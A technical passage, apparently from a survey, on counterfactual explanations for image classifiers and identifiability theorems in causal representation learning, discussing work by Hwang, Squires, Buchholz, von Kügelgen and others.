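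Pan and Bareinboim prove that knowing the causal graph is not enough to determine the distribution of counterfactual images. Part of the uncertainty comes from labelled features that depend on the one being changed. In one of their examples, a young man has no grey hair. Two structural causal models fit the same data and the same graph, but the probability that he would have had grey hair if he had been old is 40% under one and 25% under the other.

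Unlabelled features also cause problems. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether a person smiles. Age might have no effect on the result or might reverse it, but either way half the people of every age smile. An unsmiling young man would still not smile when old if age has no effect, but he would if age reverses the result.

This uncertainty is easy to miss in image editing because the software always produces some picture. The software can also reproduce correlations from its data and so change features that the edit should not affect. Pan and Bareinboim give the example of an image collection in which most of the older people are men, so making a woman look older may also make her look male. Edited images are more convincing as explanations when the classifier gives the same output for every picture that the possible causal accounts allow, because then it does not matter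 which picture is right.

### Which features a classifier can use

The central theorem of Hwang and colleagues gives an exact condition. Let T be the features that the classifier uses and W the features that the question changes. The class is causally interpretable for that question if and only if

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W),

where ND(W) contains the features that are not descendants of anything in W. In other words, the classifier may use the changed features and anything they do not affect.

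If a classifier uses only the changed features and their non-descendants, the answer is settled, because the classifier's whole input is known. The question gives the values of the changed features, and the non-descendants keep their actual values. If the classifier uses even one other descendant, that descendant's value depends on noise that the data don't determine, and we can construct two accounts that disagree, as A and B do. For a question about smiling, the answer is settled if the classifier uses only smiling and gender, but not if it also uses cheekbones. Using the image also leaves the answer unsettled, because an image is a descendant of every feature it shows.

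When the condition holds, changing W leaves all the classifier's other inputs alone. The "all other variables remained constant" of Wachter and colleagues is then correct as a causal claim and no longer a naive assumption. The following formula gives the answer:

P(Ŷ_w′ | x) = Σ_t P(Ŷ | w′ ∩ T, t ∖ W) · P(t | x).

A feature extractor first estimates the features t from the image, which gives P(t | x). The new values w′ then replace the old values of the changed features, while the remaining features, t ∖ W, stay the same. The formula averages the classifier's predictions, weighted by P(t | x). Suppose the extractor assigns a 90% probability to the photograph showing a man and 10% to it showing a woman, and the classifier gives an unsmiling man a 0.3 probability of "attractive" and an unsmiling woman 0.6. Without the smile, the probability of "attractive" would be 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33.

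Using the formula where the condition fails can give a badly wrong answer. For the smiling person with high cheekbones, removing the smile would leave the cheekbones high, and the formula would give a 100% probability that the prediction stays "attractive". The true probability is at most 50% under any account that fits the data and the graph.

A more specific question can also satisfy the condition. A classifier that uses all three features can't answer "had this person not smiled", but it can answer "had this person not smiled and had low cheekbones", because the question now supplies both values. By the criterion, this classifier can answer questions that change gender, cheekbones, both of these, smiling and cheekbones together, or all three. (The list that Hwang and colleagues print has smiling and gender in place of smiling and cheekbones. This appears to be a slip, since their theorem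 rules out that pair.)

### The price in accuracy

A designer may want answers to several questions, W₁, W₂ and so on. Hwang and colleagues prove that there is always one largest set of features that the classifier can use, namely the features that every question allows:

∩ᵢ (Wᵢ ∪ ND(Wᵢ)).

In the example, gender does not affect the other two features, so the classifier can use all three if the questions are only about changing gender. If the questions are also about changing the smile, the classifier cannot use cheekbones, because smiling affects them. It could still use other features that smiling does not affect, such as age or hair colour. Finding the largest set of usable features requires knowing only what each changed feature affects, not the rest of the causal graph.

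This produces a trade-off in which adding features can shrink the set of answerable questions but never enlarge it, and adding questions has the same effect on the set of usable features. The theorem does not determine how much accuracy a designer will lose. A feature that duplicates information in the others can be removed without reducing accuracy, while another might provide most of the predictive power.

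A classifier can also pass the test without explaining much. One that uses only gender passes for questions about smiling, and the answer is always that a smile would have made no difference. That answer is correct only because the designer removed the smile from the inputs. A classifier whose output does not depend on its input passes for every question.

The remedy also doesn't help explain a decision that an existing classifier has already made about someone. If that classifier uses cheekbones, its owner can train a replacement without them, but the replacement's counterfactuals explain only the replacement's decisions. Explaining the original decision still requires bounds, a stronger assumption or a more specific question.

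### Tests on digits and faces

Hwang and colleagues tested the criterion on images they generated from known equations, so they could calculate the true counterfactuals. Their BarMNIST dataset contains 60,000 pictures of coloured handwritten digits, some with a bar at the top. The digit, colour and bar features are all binary, and the digit feature records only whether the digit is at least 5. The digit feature affects whether there is a bar and is correlated with colour. The label is 1 if there is a bar or if the digit and colour features have different values, but random noise then reverses 10% of the labels.

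One experiment compared four classifiers, each trained on a different set of features. The classifier that used all three features (digit, colour and bar) was the most accurate, and the one that used only the digit was the least. But the most accurate classifier's estimates of what would have happened with a different digit had a large error, because changing the digit can also change the bar. The largest set that the criterion allows for this question is digit and colour. For a question about colour, which affects no other feature, all four classifiers gave correct estimates.

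The equations also imply that the best possible accuracy is 90% with all three features and about 85% with only digit and colour. Restricting the features to get a reliable answer about the digit therefore lowers the best possible accuracy by about five percentage points. The reduction would differ in another dataset.

These results confirm the algebra, and a second set of equations in which the bar affects the colour gave the same pattern. They do not show that the method would work on ordinary photographs. Hwang and colleagues supplied the correct features and graph, and the large errors came from using the formula in cases where, according to their theorem, it does not apply.

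They also used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes, including "attractive". They assumed that smiling affects whether a person has high cheekbones and an open mouth. Their own classifier used only smiling and gender. One comparison classifier added cheekbones, and another added both cheekbones and open mouth. Their classifier consistently gave higher attractiveness scores in counterfactuals where the person smiled, while the comparison classifiers often did not.

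Hwang and colleagues note that their result matches common sense, but this is weak evidence that the answers are right. Nobody knows what each celebrity's face would have looked like with a different expression, so there are no true counterfactuals to compare with the estimates. The consistency is also unsurprising, because they used a linear classifier with smiling and gender as its only inputs, and such a classifier moves every score in the same direction when the smile changes. They also asked GPT-4o to produce pictures of the same people smiling, but used these only to illustrate the question, not to make the estimates.

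### What the guarantee depends on

The method needs labels for every feature the classifier uses. Hwang and colleagues suggest getting missing labels from vision-language models, which relate pictures to text. That may work for smiles but not for unnamed factors, which researchers would first have to learn from raw data.

The designer must also know the descendants of each changed feature. This requires much less knowledge than a full causal graph, but a single mistake can remove the guarantee. If smiling narrows the eyes and the designer includes eye shape as an input, the same problem occurs as with the cheekbones. In the example, gender and smiling are correlated through a hidden common cause, and neither affects the other. If social expectations instead made women smile more, smiling would be a descendant of gender, and a classifier that used both would fail the check for questions about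 gender. The designer can't distinguish these cases from the correlation alone.

Hidden common causes of the features are not a problem by themselves, so the designer does not have to model them. For example, changing a person's expression does not change their gender, whatever made gender and smiling correlated.

Hidden common causes of a feature and the prediction are more dangerous. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* points out that existing causal methods for explaining classifiers assume there are none, and that this assumption fails for high-level features. In the balloon example, the party causes both the smile and the balloons, and the balloons cause the prediction. Smiling and the prediction are therefore correlated even if the classifier ignores the mouth.

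The theorem avoids this problem by giving the classifier the true features. A deployed system has to extract them from pixels, and its extractor might have learned to use balloons as a sign of smiling. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that extraction errors carry over into the counterfactual estimates, but they leave the problem to future work. It is more serious than ordinary inaccuracy, because such an extractor could be right about every photograph in the data and still label an unsmiling party guest as smiling. The extractor and classifier together form a classifier on pixels, which is not causally interpretable for any question under the theorem. The guarantee extends to the whole system only if the extractor would also identify the features of the counterfactual picture correctly. One way to check is to test the extractor on photographs of unsmiling people at parties and smiling people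 elsewhere.

### Other classifiers built on concepts

Hwang and colleagues start from the *concept bottleneck model*, a network that predicts a list of concepts from an image and then predicts the label from that list. A user can overwrite a concept and see what happens to the label. In the standard design, this leaves all the other concepts unchanged, so the user learns how the classifier responds to a change in that entry alone, which is useful for an audit. The result also correctly answers a causal question if the classifier uses no descendants of the altered concept.

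In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) let a change in one concept affect others. Their network learns a graph among the concepts and the label during training, with a penalty that discourages cycles. It computes counterfactuals by abduction, action and prediction on that graph. The design reduces accuracy only slightly. On CelebA, the network predicted 78.2% of the labels correctly, against 79.0% for a concept bottleneck model and 79.6% for an ordinary network.

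The learned graph describes how the network makes its inferences, which need not match causal relationships in the world. Dominici and colleagues illustrate this with a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and then heart attacks from smoking. The model might predict well, but in it, giving up smoking would have no effect on lung cancer.

Their CelebA results show how much the counterfactual answer depends on the graph. When they asked what would happen if one person wore lipstick, the network changed "not attractive" to "attractive" and added heavy makeup. But they also show part of a learned graph in which "attractive" is a cause of "wearing lipstick". If that graph has no cycles, putting on lipstick can't change attractiveness, which contradicts the first result. Hwang and colleagues object that methods like this often lack any guarantee that equally good models will give the same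 counterfactual answer.

*Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that starts from the label the user wants and produces a second list of concepts, as similar as possible to the first, that leads to that label. In the paper's example, a knee X-ray shows a narrow joint space and bone spurs, and the network grades the arthritis as 2. Removing the bone spurs from the list leaves the grade at 2. When the user asks for grade 1, the network returns a list that has a normal joint space and still has the bone spurs.

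This is the nearest-input question with concepts in place of pixels, which makes the answer much easier to read. The network learns which concepts tend to occur together, but it has no causal graph, so it can't be used to determine whether treating the joint space would also affect the bone spurs. Its developers call a counterfactual "valid" if the classifier returns the requested label for the new list, which is a much weaker requirement than counterfactual validity. They also suggest that users act on the results, for example by saving 10% more each month to get a loan, but this advice has all the weaknesses of nearest-input recourse.

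The last design does not use cheekbones. If each of the others predicts "attractive" when a person is smiling or has high cheekbones, the designs behave differently for the smiling person with high cheekbones.

| Design | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | Removes the smile and keeps the cheekbones high | Still "attractive" |
| Causal concept graph model | Removes the smile and recomputes whatever the learned graph puts downstream | Depends on the learned graph and equations |
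| Counterfactual concept bottleneck model | Looks for a similar list of concepts with the label "not attractive" | No smile and low cheekbones |
| Classifier on smiling and gender only | Removes the smile and keeps the gender | One answer for every account that fits the data |

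## Collecting data that can identify the causal variables

The classifiers in the last section used features that people had already labelled. People cannot label factors they have not named, so a computer has to learn these from raw data. Its success depends more on how people collected the data than on how much they collected.

### Why one dataset is not enough

Suppose two independent factors generate the images from a car's front camera: the car's speed, z₁, and its gap to the vehicle ahead, z₂. Measure each in standard deviations from its average, and let each follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). Their joint density is

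p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

This depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin, and rotating the axes does not change that distance. A rotation by 45 degrees gives the coordinates

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2,

which are also independent and Gaussian. If a mixing function G turns z into an image, then a second mixing function, which first undoes the rotation and then applies G, turns w into the same image. Both descriptions produce the same images equally often, so more data from this source cannot favour either one.

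The difference can make an explanation wrong. Suppose a driving system brakes whenever z₁ − z₂ is above 0.8. The car is travelling one standard deviation faster than average with an average gap, so the true factors are (1, 0) and it brakes. An analyst might call w₁ "speed", since its correlation with speed is 0.71, and set it to zero to ask whether the car would have braked at average speed. Rotating back gives true factors of (0.5, −0.5), so the speed has fallen only halfway to its average and the gap has shrunk. Because z₁ − z₂ is still 1, the analyst wrongly concludes that the speed made no difference. At average speed with the same gap, z₁ − z₂ would have been 0 and the car would not have braked.

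Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use such a rotation to show that ordinary variational autoencoders have no guarantee of finding the right factors. (A variational autoencoder trains an encoder and a decoder together and assumes a simple distribution, often a Gaussian, for the learned variables.)

The problem also arises with non-Gaussian factors. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that a nonlinear mixture of independent factors does not in general determine the factors. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations leave their joint distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every original factor. One such transformation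 stretches each factor separately until it is Gaussian, rotates the result, and then undoes the stretching.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to separate factors without labels. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and without the true factors there seemed to be no way to tell which models had succeeded. The theorem does not rule out success on a particular dataset, because real data may have structure that a method exploits. But the user has to assume that such structure exists, since a good fit to the data can't confirm it.

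The factors are harder to identify when some of them cause others. If income raises savings, a representation made of income and the noise term for savings generates the same data as one made of income and savings. Even when the variables are known, one dataset may not determine the causal arrows between them, as the example of storks and birth rates showed. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives an example in which three graphs fit the same data on X, Y and W, but X affects W in only one of them.

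### Grades of recovery

Theorems about causal representation learning (CRL) differ in how much ambiguity they leave, and each remaining ambiguity rules out some what-if questions. The best outcome is recovery up to relabelling and rescaling. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write it as

Ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(Z_π(j)),

where the Z's are the true variables, the Ẑ's are the learned ones, π is a reordering and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of a single variable. Because the units of a learned speed are unknown, an explanation can't say that the car would not have braked at 10 km/h less, unless someone calibrates the variable with labelled recordings. It can say "had the speed been the same as in that other recording", because the same function ψⱼ applies to both recordings.

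Recovery up to blocks is weaker. A learned block contains all the information about one group of true variables and none about the rest. If the position and speed of the vehicle ahead form a block, replacing the block changes both and nothing else, but there is no way to change the speed alone.

Some theorems guarantee recovery only up to mixing with surrounding parents. A surrounding parent of a variable is a direct cause of it that is also a direct cause of everything the variable directly affects. Suppose a wet road makes drivers slow down, and both wetness and speed affect the stopping distance. Wetness is then a surrounding parent of speed, and the learned variables might be wetness and the sum of speed and wetness. Lowering the learned wetness while holding the sum fixed raises the speed, which gives the wrong answer to "had the road been drier and the speed the same". If the speed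 may respond to the drier road, the question is still answerable, because the learned equation for the sum includes that response. (A variable that affects nothing else meets the definition for all its direct causes, so it may blend with any of them.)

| Recovery up to | What a learned variable may contain | A what-if it supports | A what-if it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling and rescaling | One variable in unknown units | "Had the speed been as in that other recording" | "Had the speed been 10 km/h lower" |
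| Blocks | A whole group of variables | "Had the vehicle ahead been as in that other recording" | "Had only its speed been different" |
| Mixing with surrounding parents | One variable and some of its direct causes | "Had the road been drier", with the speed responding | "Had the road been drier at the same speed" |
| Mixing with ancestors | One variable and anything upstream of it | "This change could not have affected that variable", if it is not downstream | Any question that holds an intermediate variable fixed |

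A few theorems guarantee only that the learned variables are linear combinations of the true ones. The rotated representation of speed and gap satisfies that guarantee, so the guarantee isn't enough to support what-if questions about either factor alone.

### Labels, shared views and before-and-after pairs

A suitable label on each recording rules out the rotation in the driving example. Suppose the label is the weather, and in rain the standard deviation of speed doubles while that of the gap stays the same. The cloud of points (z₁, z₂) for rainy days is longer in the direction of speed. In rain, the rotated coordinates w₁ and w₂ have a covariance of −1.5, so they are no longer independent. Among rotations, only quarter turns keep the coordinates independent in both kinds of weather, and these only swap the factors or reverse their signs. If rain changed only the average speed and the average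 gap, the cloud would move but stay round, and every rotation would still fit the data.

Khemakhem and colleagues generalise this idea to nonlinear mixing. They assume that the factors are independent given the label, and that each factor's distribution belongs to the exponential family (a broad class that includes the Gaussian), with parameters that vary with the label. They also assume that different factor values always give different images. If the parameters vary enough between labels, the data determine the factors up to a rescaling of each one and a single linear map. The linear map is often a reordering of the factors, provided that, roughly speaking, the label changes more than their averages. Almost any extra observation can be the label, including the time or the previous data point.

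The method assumes that the factors are independent given the label, which is a serious restriction for causal explanations. If income raises savings, the two are related even among applicants of the same age, so age could not serve as the label. The method suits factors that share an observed cause but do not affect one another.

Several views of the same scene can also remove ambiguity. A camera and a radar both register the gap to the vehicle ahead, but only the camera registers the colour of the sky. Suppose we train one encoder for each sensor and require their outputs to agree on every scene. The outputs then can't include sky colour, because the radar data doesn't contain it. Two encoders that gave the same constant output for every scene would also agree, so the training must reward outputs that preserve information. Contrastive learning meets both requirements by pulling together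 the outputs for two views of one scene and pushing apart the outputs for different scenes.

This determines the shared factors as a block, according to *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024). More views can make the blocks smaller. For example, if one pair of sensors shares information about speed and gap, and another about gap and weather, comparing the two blocks isolates the gap.

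Before-and-after pairs are even more informative. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) considers pairs of images of a system before and after an intervention on at most one variable, with no record of which one. The intervention must be perfect, meaning that it gives the variable a new random value independent of its usual causes. Each variable must be the target in some pairs, and all the other noise terms must stay the same within a pair. Under these and some technical conditions, two causal models produce the same distribution of pairs if and only if they are the same up to relabelling and rescaling the variables. The pairs therefore determine the causal graph and equations as well as the variables.

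The proof compares two models that fit the same pairs. Intervening on one variable restricts how the second image can differ from the first, and each target imposes a different restriction. Each target in one model therefore corresponds to a target in the other. After a perfect intervention, the new value of the target is independent of everything in the first image. This must hold in both models, so the function that translates the target from one model to the other can't involve any other variable and can only rescale the target.

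Brehmer and colleagues suggest that a video of someone handling objects could approximate such pairs. However, the requirement of unchanged noise is hard to meet, because the light may change or a second object may move by itself between two frames. The requirement is usually impossible to meet for patients or loan applicants.

### One intervention per variable

Researchers more often have data from separate environments, with one dataset of ordinary cases and others collected after interventions. Individual cases are not matched across datasets. Besides perfect interventions, the interventions can include do-interventions, which fix a variable at one value, and soft interventions, which change how a variable depends on its causes without necessarily removing the dependence.

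Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, study the simplest case, where the causal equations and the mixing function are both linear. They give an example with two causal variables, where U₁ and U₂ are independent noise terms with variance 1:

Z₂ = U₂, Z₁ = −Z₂ + U₁, X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂.

In a rival model, Z₁ = U₁ and Z₂ = U₂ do not affect each other, and X₁ = −2Z₁ + 4Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − 3Z₂. Writing X₁ and X₂ in terms of U₁ and U₂ shows that the two models produce identical data. The data remain identical after an intervention that cuts the variance of Z₂ to 1/4.

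But the two models can give different counterfactuals for individual cases. Under the original model, the observation X = (2, −1) implies that Z₁ was 0, so setting Z₁ to 0 would change nothing. Under the rival model, the same observation implies that Z₁ was 1, and setting it to 0 would change the observation to (4, −3). A classifier could easily give different outputs for (2, −1) and (4, −3).

A perfect intervention on Z₁ shows which model is right. If the intervention removes the influence of Z₂ and leaves the variance of U₁ at 1, the original model gives X₁ a variance of 8 and a covariance of −6 with X₂. In the rival model, an intervention on Z₁ can't lower the variance of X₁ below 16. An intervention on Z₂ could lower it to 8, but the covariance would then be −7.

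Squires and colleagues prove that, for linear models, one perfect intervention on each causal variable, together with data collected without interventions, is enough to determine the variables and their graph up to relabelling, once a convention has fixed each variable's scale. Researchers don't need to know which variable each intervention targeted. In the worst case, leaving out the intervention on even one variable makes recovery impossible.

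Their proof uses the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the observations. Intervening on a variable that has no causes changes this matrix by a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Intervening on any other variable changes it by a matrix of rank two. In the example, the intervention on Z₂ adds 3 to all four entries, a change of rank one, so Z₂ has no causes. The intervention on Z₁ changes the matrix by one of rank two, so Z₁ has a cause. In a larger graph, an algorithm can start with the variables that have no causes, remove their contribution and continue down the graph from causes to effects.

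With soft interventions, the same approach finds only which variables are upstream of which. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extends the result for perfect interventions to models with more causal variables than observed ones, using statistics that contain more information than covariances.

A camera does not mix its causal variables linearly, so a linear theorem says little about images. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, keep the linear equations between the causal variables and assume Gaussian noise, but they allow any smooth mixing function that never gives the same image for two different states. The mixing function is the same in every environment, so the factor by which it stretches or compresses probability cancels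 when we compare the densities of one image in two environments. Leaving aside shifts in the averages,

log pᵢ(x) − log p₀(x) = c − ½ zᵀ(Θᵢ − Θ₀)z,

where p₀ and pᵢ are the densities of image x in the ordinary data and in environment i, z is the causal state behind the image, c is a constant, and Θ₀ and Θᵢ are the precision matrices of the causal variables. The difference Θᵢ − Θ₀ again has rank one or two, which makes much of the linear argument available. One perfect intervention per variable determines the variables and the graph up to relabelling and scaling.

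The formula also leads to a training method. A network learns to tell whether an image came from the ordinary data or from environment i, and the log-odds of a perfect classifier equal the left side of the equation. If the network's last layer can only compute quadratic formulas of the right form, the layer before it has to supply the causal variables. In simulated images of five balls, whose ten coordinates were the causal variables, the learned variables had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.31 for a variational autoencoder.

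Buchholz and colleagues also give counterexamples in which their assumptions fail. If every intervention changes only a variable's noise and leaves the influence of its causes intact, any causal graph can fit the data. Do-interventions, which fix a variable at one exact value, can be worse than random ones because they confine the data to a thin slice of the possible states. With nonlinear mixing, such data may not determine the variables even up to a linear map. An experimenter who can control a variable should therefore vary it at random rather than fix it at one value.

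### Equations of any form

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) also drops the linear equations. It allows any causal equations and any smooth, invertible mixing function, but requires the number of causal variables to be known. For two variables, ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, unless the variables' distributions before and after the interventions are fine-tuned to each other. For more variables, the paper proves recovery from two different perfect interventions on each one, without ordinary data. Six variables would then require twelve datasets.

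The two interventions on one variable, v, work well together because their environments differ only in the distribution of v. When we compare the densities of an image in the two environments, everything else cancels:

log pₐ(x) − log p_b(x) = log pₐ(v) − log p_b(v).

Suppose the two interventions draw v from Gaussians with variance 1, one with mean 1 and the other with mean −1. The right side is then 2v. An optimal classifier for telling the two datasets apart would therefore recover twice the causal variable, without anyone labelling it. The theorem requires the ratio of the two densities to always rise or always fall as v increases, so that no two values of v give the same ratio.

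The experimenter does need to know which two datasets come from interventions on the same variable. This may be easy in a laboratory, where the same apparatus can run at two settings, but it is a stronger assumption than the phrase "unknown interventions" suggests. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that for interventions on single variables, knowing which ones share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to relabelling.

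Von Kügelgen and colleagues also show that an analyst can compare the strength of causal influences without knowing the variables' units. They measure the strength of an arrow by how much the joint distribution would change if the arrow were removed and the variable it points to depended instead on an independent copy of the cause. Rescaling the variables does not change this quantity, so an analyst could report that wetness influences speed more strongly in one country than in another.

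Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, need even less to recover the graph. Under their conditions, they need at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable and don't need to know how many hidden variables there are. Their main target is the graph, but explaining one decision also requires the values of the variables in that case.

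### Recordings over time

Robots and vehicles produce sequences in which each state depends on the previous one. *CITRIS* (2022), a method by Lippe and colleagues, uses sequences in which someone has recorded the target of every intervention. It assumes that each variable depends only on the state one step earlier, not on other variables in the same step, and that the rules do not change over time.

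The current variables are then independent of one another given the previous state, and the record of interventions serves the same purpose as the labels used by Khemakhem and colleagues. Suppose a person sometimes switches a lamp and sometimes opens a door. The learned variable for the lamp has to be the part of the image whose distribution changes when a lamp intervention is recorded and stays the same when a door intervention is recorded. If the person always did both in the same step, the two variables could not be separated using the recording. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, states the condition that, for every pair of variables, some intervention must target exactly one of the two.

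Even then, CITRIS recovers only the parts of a variable that respond to interventions. If the person changes the lamp's colour but never its brightness, the guarantee covers only the colour. An explanation could then use "had the lamp been red" but not "had the lamp been dimmer".

A camera that takes one frame per second may also miss the order of events. A switch and its lamp then seem to change together, which violates CITRIS's assumption that effects take at least one step. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes iCITRIS, an extension of CITRIS that allows effects within a step but needs perfect interventions, whereas CITRIS also works with soft ones. These assumptions matter in practice. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) reports that CITRIS failed to recover the known factors in data from a real physical system.

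BISCUIT (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) does not need a record of the intervention targets. It uses the robot's action, such as where its arm moved, and assumes that the action either interacts with a given variable or does not. Which variables an action interacts with may depend on the scene, since the same arm movement can press a button or miss it. The method separates variables whose patterns of interaction differ, so a robot that explores widely gives better data than one that repeats the same routine.

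### Fewer environments and less control

The requirement of one intervention per variable becomes harder to meet as the number of variables grows, but it applies only to interventions on single variables. Interventions on several variables at once can identify the causal variables with far fewer environments. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) uses do-interventions of this kind and assumes a linear mixing function, but allows causal equations of any form.

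Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that when the causal equations and the mixing are linear, a number of environments proportional to log d is enough for d variables, even if the intervention targets are unknown. For every pair of variables, one environment must intervene on the first but not the second, and another must do the opposite. A few environments can meet this condition for many variables. Suppose each variable has a code with one digit per environment, which is 1 if the environment intervenes on the variable and 0 if it doesn't. Any two different codes with the same number of 1s meet the condition. Four interventional environments can therefore cover six variables, because there are six four-digit codes with two 1s, and ten can cover 252, using codes with five 1s.

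In this model, an intervention holds its targets constant, which removes their own variation from the data. Comparing the directions of variation that disappear in each environment reveals the codes. Observational data from two noise settings are also necessary, and the ratio of a variable's noise variances in the two settings must be different for each variable. For any method, the number of environments must grow at least as fast as log d, even if all the variables are visible and the targets are known.

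Lee and colleagues also bound the error from a limited sample, whereas most of the other theorems describe what unlimited data would determine. They know of only one other work with such bounds for CRL. In that work, the guaranteed error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Such bounds matter when planning an experiment, because a variable that is identifiable in principle may still need more data than anyone can collect.

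Outside a laboratory, environments often differ in ways nobody designed. Two cities may differ in weather, traffic and driving habits at once. Earlier theorems for soft interventions, such as the one in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023), required each intervention to have a single target. Ng and colleagues allow soft or perfect interventions on one or more variables, with unknown targets and any smooth, invertible mixing function. They recover the full causal graph, and they recover each variable up to mixing with its surrounding parents.

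In exchange, they restrict the causal equations. In their main theorem, each variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. A variable Zᵢ that affects no other variable then appears in the log-density only in the term −(Zᵢ − fᵢ(causes))²/2σᵢ², so the second derivative of the log-density with respect to Zᵢ is the constant −1/σᵢ². If Zᵢ affects another variable through a curved function, the second derivative generally varies with the state. This difference makes it possible to find a variable that affects no others, remove it and repeat. Second derivatives also show which variables are directly related once the rest are held fixed, but not the direction of causation.

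This works only if the environments differ from each other in many ways. Even for a simple chain of three variables, one of the two conditions on variety requires nine environments. The theorem therefore removes the need for careful interventions but requires a larger number of varied datasets, and it is hard to check whether real datasets vary in all the necessary ways.

### What the results have in common

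Yao and colleagues argue that most of these theorems rest on the same principle. The user knows that some property of certain causal variables stays the same across certain observations, and the learner looks for a representation that preserves that property and keeps all the relevant information. If the property would fail for any representation that mixed in other variables, the invariant variables are identified as a block.

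The invariant property depends on the kind of data. In two views of one scene, the shared variables have exactly the same values. When an intervention changes one variable, the other variables that are not downstream of it keep the same distribution. In a time series, variables without an intervention keep the same distribution given the previous state. Combining several invariances can split a block of variables into single variables. A variable that no invariance covers generally remains undetermined, with exceptions such as when it is independent of the variables that the data do determine.

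In the driving example, suppose we have pairs of images with the same speed but unrelated gaps. The rotated coordinate w₁ changes with the gap, so it differs between the two images in a pair. We can therefore exclude the rotation by requiring the learned speed coordinate to have the same value in both images, without knowing what causes what.

Yao and colleagues tested whether causal interventions are necessary by simulating a change that no real intervention could produce. In a chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, they replaced Z₂ with unrelated random values but let Z₃ keep responding to the old ones. The new values of Z₂ therefore had no effect on Z₃, which still depended on values that no longer existed. The distributions of Z₁ and Z₃ stayed the same, and the method recovered both fairly well. The learned block explained 86% of the variance in Z₁ and 87% in Z₃, but only 6.5% in Z₂.

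Recovering the variables is therefore not evidence that the differences between datasets were real interventions. Learning the arrows of the causal graph, unlike recovering the variables, generally requires causal assumptions, so an analyst could identify speed and wetness correctly and still get the direction between them wrong. That error would make answers unreliable for questions that let one variable respond to the other, but not for questions that fix the values of both.

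### From interventions to individual counterfactuals

Even a correct graph with correct interventional effects does not determine what would have happened in a particular case, for the same reason that a perfect trial could not distinguish the two coin-flip worlds described earlier. If speed affects the gap to the vehicle ahead, Gaussian noise with mean zero might be added to the gap at every speed, or the sign of that noise might be reversed at low speeds. Both possibilities predict the same distribution of gaps at every speed.

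Additional assumptions about the noise can make the counterfactual unique. If the noise is additive, as in the linear models of Squires, Buchholz, Lee and their colleagues, abduction, action and prediction give a single answer. They also do so if more noise always means a larger gap, whatever the speed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make no such assumption in their nonparametric theorem, so it does not guarantee individual counterfactuals. Before-and-after pairs with unchanged noise can distinguish the two possibilities directly. Brehmer and colleagues point out that redefining variables one at a time can preserve the results of every intervention while changing the distribution of such pairs.

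As with the classifiers on labelled features, the problem does not arise when a question specifies every causal variable, provided that those variables determine the whole image.

The table lists what each kind of data can determine if its assumptions hold.

| Data | Main assumptions | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset | Unknown nonlinear mixing | Neither the variables nor the graph |
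| Labelled conditions (Khemakhem and colleagues) | Factors are independent given the label, and labels change more than averages | Factors up to relabelling and rescaling |
| Several views of each scene (Yao and colleagues) | The views share some factors, and we know which views belong together | The shared factors as a block |
| Before-and-after pairs (Brehmer and colleagues) | Perfect interventions on every variable, with all other noise unchanged | Variables up to relabelling and rescaling, the graph and the equations |
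| Ordinary data and one perfect intervention per variable (Squires and colleagues; Buchholz and colleagues) | Linear equations, with either linear mixing, or Gaussian noise and nonlinear mixing | Variables up to relabelling and scaling, and the graph |
| Ordinary data and one soft intervention per variable (the same two works) | As above, and the interventions change more than the noise | Which variables are upstream of which |
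| Two perfect interventions per variable (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | Any equations, a known number of variables and known pairs of datasets | Variables up to relabelling and rescaling, and the graph |
| Time series with recorded targets (CITRIS) | Effects take at least one step, and interventions separate every pair of variables | The parts of each variable that respond to interventions |
| About log d environments with several unknown targets each (Lee and colleagues) | Linear equations and mixing, and two noise settings | Variables up to relabelling and scaling, the graph and the targets |
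| Many environments with unplanned changes (Ng and colleagues) | Added Gaussian noise and enough variety between environments | The graph, and variables up to mixing with surrounding parents |

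## Testing a learned causal representation

The identifiability theorems mostly describe what an ideal learner could recover from unlimited data that meet certain assumptions, but a real encoder trains on a finite dataset and may learn different variables. Researchers therefore test a method on a system whose causal variables they already know and compare the learned variables with the true ones.

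### Three scores

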